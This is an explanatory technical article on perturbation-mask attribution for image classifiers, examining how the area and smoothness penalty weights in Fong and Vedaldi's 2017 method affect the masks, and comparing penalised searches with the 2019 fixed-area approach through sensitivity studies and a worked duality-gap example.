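# Fixed-area extremal perturbation masks and their sensitivity to area and smoothness settings

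## What is a perturbation mask, and what did its designer have to set?

A perturbation mask is a map over a picture that marks the part an image classifier relies on for its answer. An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a number for each class it knows, such as "flute" or "espresso". Such networks are often accurate, but they compute these numbers using millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular photograph was classified as a flute. Attribution tries to answer that question for a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the usual answer as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides credit or blame for the prediction among the features. In an image the features are pixels, so the list forms a picture too.

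Most attribution methods for images trace the network's activity backwards from the output to the pixels. Perturbation methods instead change the image and measure the effect on the output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, framed the search for the most informative change as an optimisation problem whose solution is the mask. Their method had about a dozen settings. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, proposed removing the most troublesome ones by fixing the share of the image that the mask covers. Whether this removes the arbitrary choices or only moves them depends on what the original settings did.

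### The mask, the blur and the score

The 2017 paper opens with three pictures. The first is a photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, classifies as a flute with probability 0.9973. The second is the same photograph with one region blurred, which reduces the flute probability to 0.0007. The third is the mask that produced the blur.

A mask $m$ gives every pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel stays as it is, and at 0 it gets the full perturbation. In between, the mask acts as a dose. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the strongest blur allowed, pixel $u$ gets a Gaussian blur of standard deviation

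$$\sigma(u) = \sigma_{\max}\,(1 - m(u)),$$

which means that its new colour is a weighted average of the colours around it, with weights that fall off as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma(u)^2}$ at distance $d$. With $\sigma_{\max}=10$, the 2017 value, a pixel with $m(u)=0.5$ gets a blur of 5 pixels. (The 2017 paper prints the blur as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur the kept pixels most and contradicts its own formulas for the other perturbations. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has the sign right, and so does the 2019 paper.) The perturbed image is written $m \otimes x$. To compute it quickly, Fong and colleagues prepare a stack of progressively blurrier copies of the image and interpolate between them at each pixel. A small change in the mask then makes a small change in the image, and this matters later, because gradient descent needs it.

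The designer can perturb a region in several ways. Fong and Vedaldi tried blurring it, replacing it with a constant colour, and filling it with random noise. They preferred effects that could plausibly occur in a photograph, arguing that an explanation is only as meaningful as the changes it is based on.

The score is the classifier output that the mask is meant to explain. Fong and colleagues write it as $\Phi(x)$, and the 2017 paper uses $f_c$. A classifier first computes a raw number for each class, with no fixed range. A final step called softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, such as the flute's 0.9973. The 2017 defaults use the probability as the score, while the 2019 experiments use the raw number.

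### Preserving and deleting

The preservation objective is to find a small region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred. For the flute photograph, this would be a small region that is enough for GoogLeNet to still classify the image as a flute. The deletion objective, which was used for the flute mask, is to find a small region that sharply lowers the score when blurred. Fong and colleagues also use a hybrid objective, which maximises the score of the kept region minus the score of its complement, $\Phi(m \otimes x) - \Phi((1-m)\otimes x)$.

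Preservation and deletion can give different masks. If a photograph shows two flutes, keeping one may well be enough to preserve the score, but destroying the score would mean blurring both. Fong and Vedaldi found that deletion gave better-looking masks. In their *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, they suggest that this is because there is always some evidence for a class to remove, whereas a mask may be unable to raise the low score of a difficult image without introducing artifacts.

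The 2017 and 2019 papers use opposite conventions for deletion masks, which causes confusion. In the 2017 paper, 0 means "blur", so the deletion mask is low on the flute and high everywhere else, and the paper displays 1 minus the mask. In the 2019 paper, the mask is 1 on the region of interest under both objectives, and deletion feeds the network $(1-m)\otimes x$.

Unlike an ordinary heat map, a mask is a claim about how an edit will affect the classifier's score, so anyone can check it by making the edit and running the classifier again. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photograph of a pickup truck that scored 0.717. A competing method, contrastive excitation backprop, had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the score to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from their own mask lowered it to 0.018. This is only one image, and the comparison uses the quantity their method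 optimises, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

### Why the score alone is not enough

The designer must penalize the mask's area, because optimizing the score alone can produce a mask that is useless as an explanation. For preservation, keeping the whole photograph leaves the score at 0.9973 but doesn't show where the flute is. For deletion, blurring the whole photograph is similarly effective and uninformative. Fong and colleagues point out that larger perturbations have larger effects on average, so the search has to be for small perturbations with large effects. Later methods have the same problem. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) compares the network's internal features, whereas Fong and Vedaldi compare class scores, but it also adds an area term because its loss "benefits from large masked areas".

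An area penalty does not prevent the other failure. Neural networks respond to patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs, and an optimiser that can set each mask value freely will find such patterns. Fong and Vedaldi show two examples. The score for a cup of espresso falls from 0.9964 to 0.0000 after the mask adds structured swirls along the rim. The score for a maypole falls from 0.9568 to 0.0000, although the mask leaves the pole in place and adds sharp artifacts to the sky. Judged by the score alone, both are excellent deletion masks, but they are useless for explaining how the network treats ordinary pictures.

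Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, give an idea of how reliably this happens. They optimised masks for the raw class score, with a penalty for missing a target area but no smoothness requirement. They tested 100 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures for this work. All 100 resulting maps were fragmented, with the largest connected patch holding on average 2.4% of the selected pixels. They then ran the same procedure on an entirely black picture, targeting each possible class in turn. The mask could only mix black with one replacement colour, yet GoogLeNet gave the requested class as its top answer in 97.9% of 999 trials. The picture contained no objects, so the evidence for the class came from the pattern in the mask. Their procedure differs from the 2017 one in several respects, so 97.9% is not a failure rate for Fong and Vedaldi's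 masks, but it is a good indication of how much an area penalty alone fails to prevent.

Hence the second demand, that the mask be smooth. A broad, soft-edged region has much less room to encode a pattern of this sort.

### The full 2017 objective

Putting the demands together, Fong and Vedaldi look for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \|1-m\|_1 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{u} \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\Phi\big(M \otimes x(\cdot-\tau)\big)\big].$$

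This is the deletion version. For preservation, $\|m\|_1$ replaces $\|1-m\|_1$ and the score enters with a minus sign.

The first term penalizes blurred area. $\|1-m\|_1$ adds up $1-m(u)$ over the mask, so a fully blurred cell counts 1 and a half-blurred cell counts one half. Ideally, the mask would be strictly 0 or 1 and the term would count its blurred cells, but the resulting optimization problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* presents the sum over a continuous mask as a relaxation of it.

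The second term is total variation, a measure of roughness. $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in mask value from one cell to its neighbours, and the term raises each change to the power $\beta$ before adding them up. When $\beta$ is above 1, sharp edges are penalised more than gradual ones. With $\beta=3$, an edge that goes from 0 to 1 in one jump adds $1^3=1$ to the penalty, while one spread over four steps of 0.25 adds $4\times 0.25^3 \approx 0.06$. With $\beta=1$ both edges would add exactly 1, so the designer could not use this term to favour the gradual one.

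The third term is the score averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image, called jitter. If the photograph moves by two pixels, a mask that covers the flute still more or less covers it, but a pattern that depends on exact alignment with particular pixels stops working.

The optimiser adjusts values on a 28×28 grid, which the method enlarges and blurs to get the full-size mask $M$, so each value controls a soft patch of the picture. The coarse grid therefore limits fine detail even without the roughness penalty. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists total variation, the coarse grid and jitter as ways to avoid adversarial solutions, and describes the method's optimisation tricks as key to visually compelling results.

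The program solves the problem in a loop. It enlarges the current mask, applies the blur to a shifted copy of the photograph and runs the classifier on the result. Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the whole sum with respect to each of the 784 mask values, which measures how much the sum would change if that value moved a little. The program moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, clips it to lie between 0 and 1, draws a new shift and repeats. The classifier's weights never change. Because this is a local search, it ends in a mask that small changes cannot improve much, though a quite different mask might do better. The designer therefore also has to choose the starting mask.

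Fong and Vedaldi published these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Score | softmax probability of the target class, GoogLeNet |
| Perturbation | Gaussian blur, maximum standard deviation 10 |
| Area weight $\lambda_1$ | 0.0001 |
| Roughness weight $\lambda_2$ | 0.01 |
| Roughness exponent $\beta$ | 3 |
| Mask grid | 28×28 |
| Enlargement | 8 times |
| Blur of the enlarged mask | 5 |
| Jitter | random whole-number shift below 4 |
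| Optimiser | Adam (gradient descent with a step size adapted to each value), learning rate 0.1 |
| Iterations | 300 |
| Starting mask | centred disc |

To choose the starting disc, the program tries radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and takes the smallest disc whose blurring achieves at least 99% of the drop that blurring the whole image would achieve. If no disc reaches that threshold, the search starts from a completely blurred image. The program also softens the disc's edge so that the edge does not trigger an artifact. The authors had tried starting from random values and from uniform masks of 0, 0.5 and 1, and found that a rough cover of the object worked best. They say they tuned the defaults to GoogLeNet, and they chose them with the 28×28 grid in mind.

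The default values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$ do not guarantee a smooth mask either. The maypole mask used them and still has artifacts in the sky. Its perturbation was a constant colour instead of the default blur, which makes sharp colour contrasts easier to produce. It also lowered the scores of the top five classes together, where the default lowers one. The smoothness of a mask therefore depends on a combination of settings, of which $\lambda_2$ is only the most obvious.

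### Three terms without a common unit

The two penalty weights set how strongly the objective discourages blurred area and roughness. If the formula is read literally, with sums over the 784 cells of the grid, then at $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ blurring one cell completely adds a penalty equal to 0.0001 of probability, and blurring the entire flute photograph adds 0.0784. The drop in probability from 0.9973 to 0.0007 lowers the objective by 0.9966, so even blurring everything would be better than leaving the flute alone. The area term therefore serves to select a small mask among the many that destroy the score. Roughness is penalized much more heavily. A blurred square of 10×10 cells with hard edges adds 0.01 for area and 0.4 for total variation, though softening each edge into four equal steps reduces the 0.4 to roughly 0.025.

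Nothing about flutes or GoogLeNet determines these penalty weights. Their effect also depends on the score used. A probability can change by at most one, but a raw class score can change by many units, so with a raw score the same $\lambda_1$ would make the area penalty almost negligible.

This is the complaint that Fong and colleagues raise in 2019. They write the preservation problem as

$$m_{\lambda,\beta} = \operatorname*{argmax}_m \; \Phi(m \otimes x) - \lambda\|m\|_1 - \beta\,\mathcal{S}(m),$$

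where $\mathcal{S}$ measures irregularity and $\beta$ is now the weight on it, no longer an exponent. The response of the model, the area of the mask and its regularity are, they say, "not commensurate". The trade-off is hard to control numerically, and it obscures what the analysis means.

The area weight sets how much the score must improve to justify a slightly larger mask. Karimzadeh and colleagues call the area weight in their own loss "a user preference", and it is reasonable to let users choose it. But the weight doesn't show someone looking at a finished mask whether this is the region that mattered. Suppose one researcher makes a flute mask with $\lambda_1=0.0001$ and another makes one with $\lambda_1=0.001$. If the second mask is smaller and leaves the flute probability a little higher, each may be the best possible mask under its own weights. Ranking them would require a single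 rule for trading area against probability, and the two researchers have already chosen different ones.

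## How much did the earlier masks change with their settings?

Both weights in that example come from the 2017 paper, in which Fong and Vedaldi used $\lambda_1=0.0001$ for most of their pictures and $\lambda_1=0.001$ for their tests of how well the masks locate objects. If a tenfold change in the weight gives a very different mask, that is a good reason to get rid of the weight. Sarpong and Commey present this as an advantage of fixing the area, writing that it "avoids sensitivity to the Lagrange multiplier" (the area weight). But showing that masks are sensitive to the weight requires changing only the weight, and most published comparisons either change several settings at once or leave the penalty weights alone.

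### Different weights for different tasks

Fong and Vedaldi adjusted the settings to the job:

| Use | Score to lower | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most pictures | one class | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Locating objects | top five classes | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Espresso with swirls | top five classes | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Maypole with artifacts in the sky | top five classes | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3 |

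The espresso mask also used a learning rate of 1, ten times the default, and combined all three kinds of perturbation. So its weak penalties are only one possible reason for the swirls.

Fong and Vedaldi explain in their supplement that, to locate objects, they lowered the scores of the top five classes so that the mask would cover more of the object, and changed $\lambda_1$ and $\beta$ to get "sharper, less coarsely smoothed masks". They report results for both these settings and the default ones, which is the closest the 2017 work comes to a sensitivity test. In the localisation test, a program thresholds the mask, draws a box around what remains and compares it with a box that a person drew around the object. The prediction counts as an error if the area the boxes share is less than half of the area they cover together. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the default settings gave errors of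 48.4%, 46.1% and 46.0% under three ways of choosing the threshold, and the localisation settings gave 44.0%, 43.1% and 43.2%.

A difference of three or four points is enough to change the ranking of methods. Under the simplest rule, which keeps every pixel above a set fraction of the map's maximum, the 2017 paper's method ranks first of six with 44.0% error, ahead of the plain gradient with 46.0%. With the default settings it would have come fourth. Fong and Vedaldi chose between the two sets of settings fairly, on 5,000 separate training photographs, where the errors were 41.9% and 39.6%. Still, the masks in the paper's main pictures are not the ones that won this comparison, and because three settings changed together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from $\lambda_1$.

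The other test was the pointing game, in which the strongest point of the map must fall on an object of the named class. The localisation settings scored 37.5% on all images and 30.6% on difficult ones, and the supplement gives 36.40% and 28.21% for the defaults. The default figures are identical to those the main paper gives for the gradient method, so one pair may be a copying error.

### What the area weight costs

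Area is very cheap at the default weight, and the localisation weight makes it ten times as expensive. With the L1 term summed over the 784 cells of the mask, blurring half the image costs

$$392 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.04 \quad\text{or}\quad 392 \times 0.001 \approx 0.39,$$

so at the higher weight the blur has to lower the probability by 0.39 just to break even.

Blurring also leaves some of the evidence in place, which limits how far the probability can fall. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) fully blurred 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs using the 2017 paper's blur. ResNet-50, another convolutional network, still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A full blur therefore lowered the probability by at most 0.68 on average, which is less than the 0.78 penalty for a full blur at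 $\lambda_1=0.001$.

All of this depends on the area term being a sum over cells. The notation $\|1-m\|_1$ means a sum, and the weights that Fong and Vedaldi chose for other grids fit that reading. They also applied masks to the internal layers of VGG-16, another network, with one mask cell for each position in the layer. They used $\lambda_1=0.00005$ on a 112×112 grid, 0.0001 on a 28×28 grid, 0.005 on a 13×13 grid and 0.01 on a 7×7 grid, and they remark that smaller grids need a stronger area penalty and a weaker roughness penalty. A sum would explain the stronger area penalty, since each cell needs a larger weight when there are fewer of them. The area penalty for deleting everything would then be 0.63, 0.08, 0.85 and 0.49 on these four grids. If the term were an average over cells, that penalty would equal $\lambda_1$, and it would have risen 200-fold between the largest grid and the smallest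 for no obvious reason.

(Anyone who writes a version of the method that averages over the 784 cells has to multiply $\lambda_1$ by 784 to get the same price. Copying the number 0.0001 into such a program makes the area practically free.)

The penalty weights also help explain a failure that Fong and Vedaldi noticed by eye but did not test. When objects were very small, the method did not produce a clear mask, and they blamed the L1 and total-variation terms. Their supplement, however, says that the method does surprisingly well on some very small traffic lights. If they are right about the cause, roughness is probably the bigger obstacle. At the localisation settings, blurring a single cell completely and leaving its neighbours sharp adds a penalty of 0.001 for area and 0.04 for roughness, since the cell differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours. If the classifier gives a small object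 in a crowded scene a probability of only 0.03, even reducing that score to zero would not offset these penalties. A fainter blur would be penalised less but would also reduce the score less.

Some later designs penalize area only after the mask has had an effect. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a model that learns to produce masks and applies the L1 penalty only to examples where the mask already works, which for deletion means that the classifier gets the image wrong once the region is gone. The area penalty therefore can't stop a mask from forming. But a model that trains on preservation and deletion together has a separate area weight for each, so the designer has one more number to choose.

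### Blur, stopping point and random seed

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied how much the maps from seven attribution methods, including the 2017 masks, change when the user changes one setting. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained on images with small misleading changes so that it reacts less to them. This training lowers accuracy. The robust GoogLeNet classifies 51% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, against 69% for the ordinary one. They tested the methods on 1,735 photographs that all four networks classify correctly.

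For the 2017 masks, they compared the map at the default blur radius of 10 with maps at 5 and 30. They also compared the map after the default 300 iterations with maps after 10, 150 and 450. The 2017 method normally starts from a centred disc, so to test the effect of the random seed, they started from random values instead and compared one seed with four others. They argue that the disc biases the search towards photographs with one main object, which make up most of ImageNet.

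Three metrics measured the similarity between maps. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, a correlation of edge histograms compares the directions of the maps' edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark. Identical maps score 1 on all three.

Changing only the seed gave an average SSIM of 0.74 for GoogLeNet and 0.72 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.96 and 0.95 for their robust versions. So with an ordinary network, a different random starting mask can produce a noticeably different explanation of the same prediction, even when everything else stays the same.

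As the blur radius grew, the ordinary ResNet's maps became noisier and more scattered, while the robust ResNet's became smoother and more compact. This would be expected if the optimiser can exploit more patterns in the ordinary network, but Bansal and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The stopping point may be the most troubling setting, because it should not matter once the search has converged. It mattered less for the robust networks, where the search settled within about 10 steps. For the ordinary ResNet, Bansal and colleagues show the mask for a photograph of a studio couch at many points in a 450-step run. The mask is stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 and noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default of 300 steps falls among the noisy ones. The total loss, which includes both penalties, also fluctuates, with a peak around step 100. They chose this photograph because it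 showed one of the largest differences between the two networks, but maps for ordinary networks also change more with the number of steps on average over the whole set.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the changes affect how accurate a map appears to be, using localisation error and two scores based on editing the image. Deletion removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and measures how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion adds them to a blank image in the same order and measures how quickly the probability rises. For the 2017 masks on ResNet-50, the average localisation error was 0.27, and its standard deviation across seeds for a single photograph averaged 0.19. The average Insertion score was 0.62, with a corresponding standard deviation of 0.06. Localisation error therefore depends heavily on the seed, and the Insertion score much less so.

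These spreads nearly vanish in the averages that papers usually report. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the Insertion score over all photographs before comparing settings, changing the blur radius produced 16.6 times as much spread as changing the seed, and changing the number of iterations produced 74 times as much.

The factor of 74 compares changes in an average, so it does not show how much more the stopping point changes an individual mask than the seed does. A new seed makes some maps better and others worse, and most of this cancels, so the average can stay stable even when individual maps change a great deal. If the changes were independent from one photograph to the next, averaging over 1,735 of them would shrink the spread by a factor of about 42. A new blur radius or stopping point can make many maps better or worse together, and those changes do not cancel. Part of the 74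 may also come from including masks after 10 iterations, a thirtieth of the default, when the mask search on an ordinary network is far from finished.

Bansal and colleagues kept $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at the 2017 defaults throughout. Their study is good evidence that the 2017 masks are unstable, but it doesn't show that the penalty weights cause the instability. Fixing the area also wouldn't remove the settings they varied, since a fixed-area search still needs a blur, a starting mask and a stopping point.

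Agarwal and Nguyen dropped the L1 term, the total-variation term, the jitter and the 300-step limit. They wanted to fill the deleted region with realistic content from a generative model, and thought the two penalties "introduce strong biases" that get in the way. Their replacement, MP2, starts with nothing blurred. At each step it blurs the two additional cells of the 28×28 grid with the largest gradients, until the class probability reaches chance level (0.001 for ImageNet). Even with the ordinary blur, localisation error fell from 29.35% to 24.4%, and the Deletion score improved slightly, from 0.165 to 0.153.

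So a mask can do well on these tests without penalty weights. But the improvement could have come just as easily from the step-by-step growth, the all-or-nothing cells or the new stopping rule as from removing the penalties. The stopping rule is also a problem because a fully blurred photograph often keeps a probability far above 0.001, and in some cases the mask covers the whole image.

### A sweep of the weights on brain scans

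In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) varied the two penalty weights one at a time, using brain images rather than photographs. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using three-dimensional maps of grey matter, which shrinks in the disease. Then they adapted the 2017 objective to find a single mask for a whole group of patients. Where the mask is low, it raises the grey-matter value towards 1 to imitate restored tissue. They searched for the smallest restoration that makes the network stop recognising the disease.

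The area weight $\lambda_1$ and the smoothness weight $\lambda_2$ were each tested at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 while the other was held fixed. Raising $\lambda_1$ shrank the mask until only scattered points remained, while raising $\lambda_2$ made it cover more of the brain. Because both weights affected the mask's size, getting smoother masks of the same size would have required adjusting both.

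Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the method is stable. They divided the brain into 120 regions, added up each mask's changes in each region, and compared these totals by cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that two masks distribute their changes among the regions in the same proportions. Masks whose weights differed tenfold, in either $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$, had a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98, higher than the 0.80 between masks for different patients. This comparison is a bit loose, because the masks for single patients used penalty weights 100 times as large. Over the full thousandfold range, the similarity fell to 0.83 for $\lambda_1$ and 0.72 for $\lambda_2$.

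Cosine similarity ignores overall size. If one mask alters three regions by 10, 5 and 1 units and another alters them by 100, 50 and 10, their similarity is exactly 1, although the second mask makes ten times as much change. The high values are therefore evidence that the masks stayed in roughly the same places, but not that they stayed the same size, which clearly changed in the pictures.

Every mask in the sweep worked very well as a deletion mask, lowering the average probability of Alzheimer's disease below one in a million, so the network's output could not have shown which size was right. The choice between masks depended on the penalties. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues picked $\lambda_1=0.0001$ and $\lambda_2=0.01$, which are also the 2017 defaults, by looking at the masks and at how stable the loss was.

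The same numbers had a quite different effect here, though. Their mask has 121×145×121 values, about 2.1 million, so if the area term is a sum, altering the entire volume at $\lambda_1=0.0001$ adds a penalty of about 212. Altering the entire 28×28 grid adds a penalty of only 0.078.

They also varied the exponents, including the one on the area term, which the 2017 method leaves at 1. With an area exponent of 2, the mask changed drastically, and its similarity to the others fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. Squaring reduces the penalty for altering a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) by 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.01. The optimiser therefore altered almost everything a little, and 97.5% of the mask's values ended up below 0.95. With the exponent they chose, 0.1, the penalty for the same change is 0.79, nearly as much as for altering the voxel completely, which favours masks that concentrate their changes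 in a few places. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) therefore includes both exponents and both weights among the values that a user must choose to balance the objective.

It is unclear how far these results apply to photographs. A group mask is based on scans from many patients, aligned so that each voxel covers the same part of the brain in every scan. This probably makes its position more stable than that of a mask for a single photograph. The effect of both weights on mask size seems more likely to apply to photographs, since it follows from what the penalties do.

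### The side-by-side pictures of 2019

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi offer pictures as evidence that the 2017 masks were unstable. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, they show masks from both methods for the first 60 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, a good choice because it rules out picking photographs that flatter the new method. They observe that the 2017 masks always form one connected patch, so they miss the second object when a photograph shows two of a kind. Some of the masks also lie completely off the object or look speckled. In the main paper, they call the stability that comes from controlling the area "obvious" in examples like these.

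Fong and colleagues report that the new masks look better, but their comparison changes much more than the area constraint. The 2019 masks explain VGG16, running in the PyTorch software, while the 2017 masks explain GoogLeNet, running in Caffe. They did this to be fair to the older method, whose settings suited GoogLeNet. But because the network changes along with the method, a 2017 mask that looks wrong might accurately show what GoogLeNet relies on. The 2019 masks are also optimized to preserve the raw class score, whereas the 2017 defaults lower the softmax probability. Even the area varies among the new masks, because the method picked one for each photograph, from 5% for a mousetrap to 80% for a vulture.

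The word "stable" is also ambiguous, since it could mean consistent across photographs or across settings. The pictures show one mask per method for each photograph, with the weights unchanged, so they can show only that the 2017 method fails on some photographs at one group of settings. That is a real defect, but it isn't evidence that the masks change with the settings, because the method could fail on the same photographs at every value of $\lambda_1$.

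The two visible faults have other plausible causes. Fong and colleagues attribute the single connected patch to the smoothness penalty, but the 2017 search also starts from a single disc, which Bansal and colleagues identified as a strong bias. The speckles look much like the noise that appeared and disappeared during the studio couch run, where the weights never changed. Fong and Vedaldi reported in 2017 that the search sometimes fails to converge, citing a photograph of a holster that caused problems for several networks.

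Fong and colleagues write only that the instability is "most likely in part" due to the trade-off between the penalties. The brain study gives them some support, since the search there failed to converge at $\lambda_2=0.1$ until Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth. A large penalty weight can evidently make the search unstable. Measuring how much of the instability with photographs comes from the weights would require varying $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately, keeping GoogLeNet, the starting disc and the photographs the same, and checking that each search had converged before comparing the size and position of the masks.

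## Is fixing the area the same as penalising it?

With an area penalty, a researcher chooses a price for area and finds out afterwards how large the mask is. Fong and colleagues choose the area $a$ first, as a fraction of the image, and then look for

$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} \Phi(m\otimes x),$$

where $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. This may look like a more convenient route to the same masks. Someone who wants to keep 10% of a photograph could, after all, try one penalty weight after another until the mask covers 10%. For some photographs this works, but for others no weight will ever give a 10% mask, however finely the researcher searches.

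### The best score at each area

Let $F(a)$ be the highest score of any mask in $\mathcal{M}$ with area $a$. At $a=0$ this is the score of the fully blurred photograph, and at $a=1$ it is the score of the original. A fixed-area mask is a mask of area $a$ that achieves $F(a)$.

A penalised mask maximises the score minus $\lambda$ times the area. (The roughness penalty can wait. Assume for now that both methods search the same smooth masks.) All masks of the same area pay the same penalty, so only the highest-scoring one at each area can win, and the search amounts to choosing the area that maximises

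$$F(a) - \lambda a.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of the whole image, about 0.078 at the 2017 defaults.

A mask that is optimal under an area penalty is also optimal among masks of the same area. Any other mask of that area would have the same penalty, so if it scored higher, it would have been the penalised optimum instead. Everett made this point for optimisation in general in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). He called the use of penalty weights "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it does find solves the constrained problem.

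The reverse holds only for some curves. On a plot of $F$ against area, a line of slope $\lambda$ through the curve at area $a$ meets the vertical axis at $F(a)-\lambda a$, which is the quantity the penalised search maximises. The search therefore selects the point where the highest line of slope $\lambda$ touches the curve, and that point gives the area of the mask.

If $F$ is concave, each extra bit of area adds no more to the score than the bit before. The tangent at any point then lies on or above the whole curve, so the researcher can get any area $a$ by setting $\lambda$ to the slope $F'(a)$. For example, if $F(a)=10\sqrt{a}$, the slope is $5/\sqrt{a}$. A weight of 10 then gives a mask of 25%, and a weight of 20 gives a mask of 6.25%. Fixing the area at those values gives the same masks.

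In this case $\lambda$ is the marginal value of area, or how much a little more area would raise the score at the point where the search stops. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive the general result that the weight equals the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the constraint loosens.

The weight $\lambda$ can be awkward to use even when the curve is concave. If $F(a)=12a$, any $\lambda$ above 12 gives an empty mask, any $\lambda$ below 12 gives the whole photograph, and at exactly 12 every area ties. A positive $\lambda$ also can't select an area beyond the peak of $F$, and some photographs do have such a peak. One photograph of a porcupine scores higher with about 15% preserved than with everything preserved.

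### Areas that no weight selects

The table below uses invented scores for which $F$ is not concave. Each row after the first subtracts a different penalty, and the last column gives the area with the highest total.

| | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(a)$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 12 | |
| $F(a)-50a$ | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −9 | −28 | 0% |
| $F(a)-30a$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −12 | 20% |
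| $F(a)-15a$ | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| $F(a)-5a$ | 0 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 40% |
| $F(a)-2a$ | 0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 80% |

The mask is empty at every weight $\lambda$ above 45. As $\lambda$ falls, the mask jumps to 20% of the image at 45, to 40% at 10 and to 80% at 2.5. No weight selects a 10% mask, because it beats the empty mask only when $\lambda<30$ and the 20% mask only when $\lambda>60$. No weight selects a 5% mask either, since $\lambda$ would have to be both below 40 and above 46.7. A fixed-area search returns both the 5% and 10% masks when set to those areas.

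The straight line from the empty mask to the 20% mask passes above both missing points. At 10% the line is at 4.5, while $F$ is 3. Choosing between the empty mask and the 20% mask by coin toss would give an average score of 4.5 and keep 10% of the image on average. At any penalty weight, this average beats the real 10% mask, and one of the two masks does at least as well as the average.

The difference between 4.5 and 3 is a duality gap. The Lagrangian of the fixed-area problem is the score minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the mask's area exceeds the target. For any $\lambda$, its maximum over all masks is an upper bound on $F(a)$, because those masks include the best one with the target area, for which the penalty is zero. At 10% the lowest bound is 4.5, from $\lambda=45$. At 20% it is 9, which is exactly $F$. As Boyd and Vandenberghe explain, such bounds always hold, but the best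 one usually equals the true optimum only when the problem is convex. For masks, that would require the score to be a concave function of the mask, and there is no reason to expect this of a neural network.

This limitation qualifies Everett's "fail-safe". A letter in reply, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, describes simple non-convex problems that can be solved immediately for every weight, but with no apparent way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the one wanted. Someone who wants a 10% mask has a similar problem, because the nearest masks available are the empty one and the 20% one. For a class of problems in which every variable must be 0 or 1, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that using weights can find an optimal solution only if it is an extreme point (a corner) of the relevant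 convex set. In the table, the corners are at 0%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which no penalty weight produces the constrained solution. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. But minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$ gives $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which exceeds the limit on $\sin x$, and 0 for every $c$ above 1, where $\cos x$ is as large as it can be. At $c=1$ these two points tie. Even the theoretically correct multiplier, $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, doesn't select the solution.

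Whether real photographs give curves like the one in the table depends on how the parts of an image jointly affect the score. If each cell added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, the best mask would include the most valuable cells first, and $F$ would be concave. $F$ stops being concave when regions add more to the score together than they do separately. For example, half a flute might add almost nothing until the other half is visible.

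### What happens when the scores change scale

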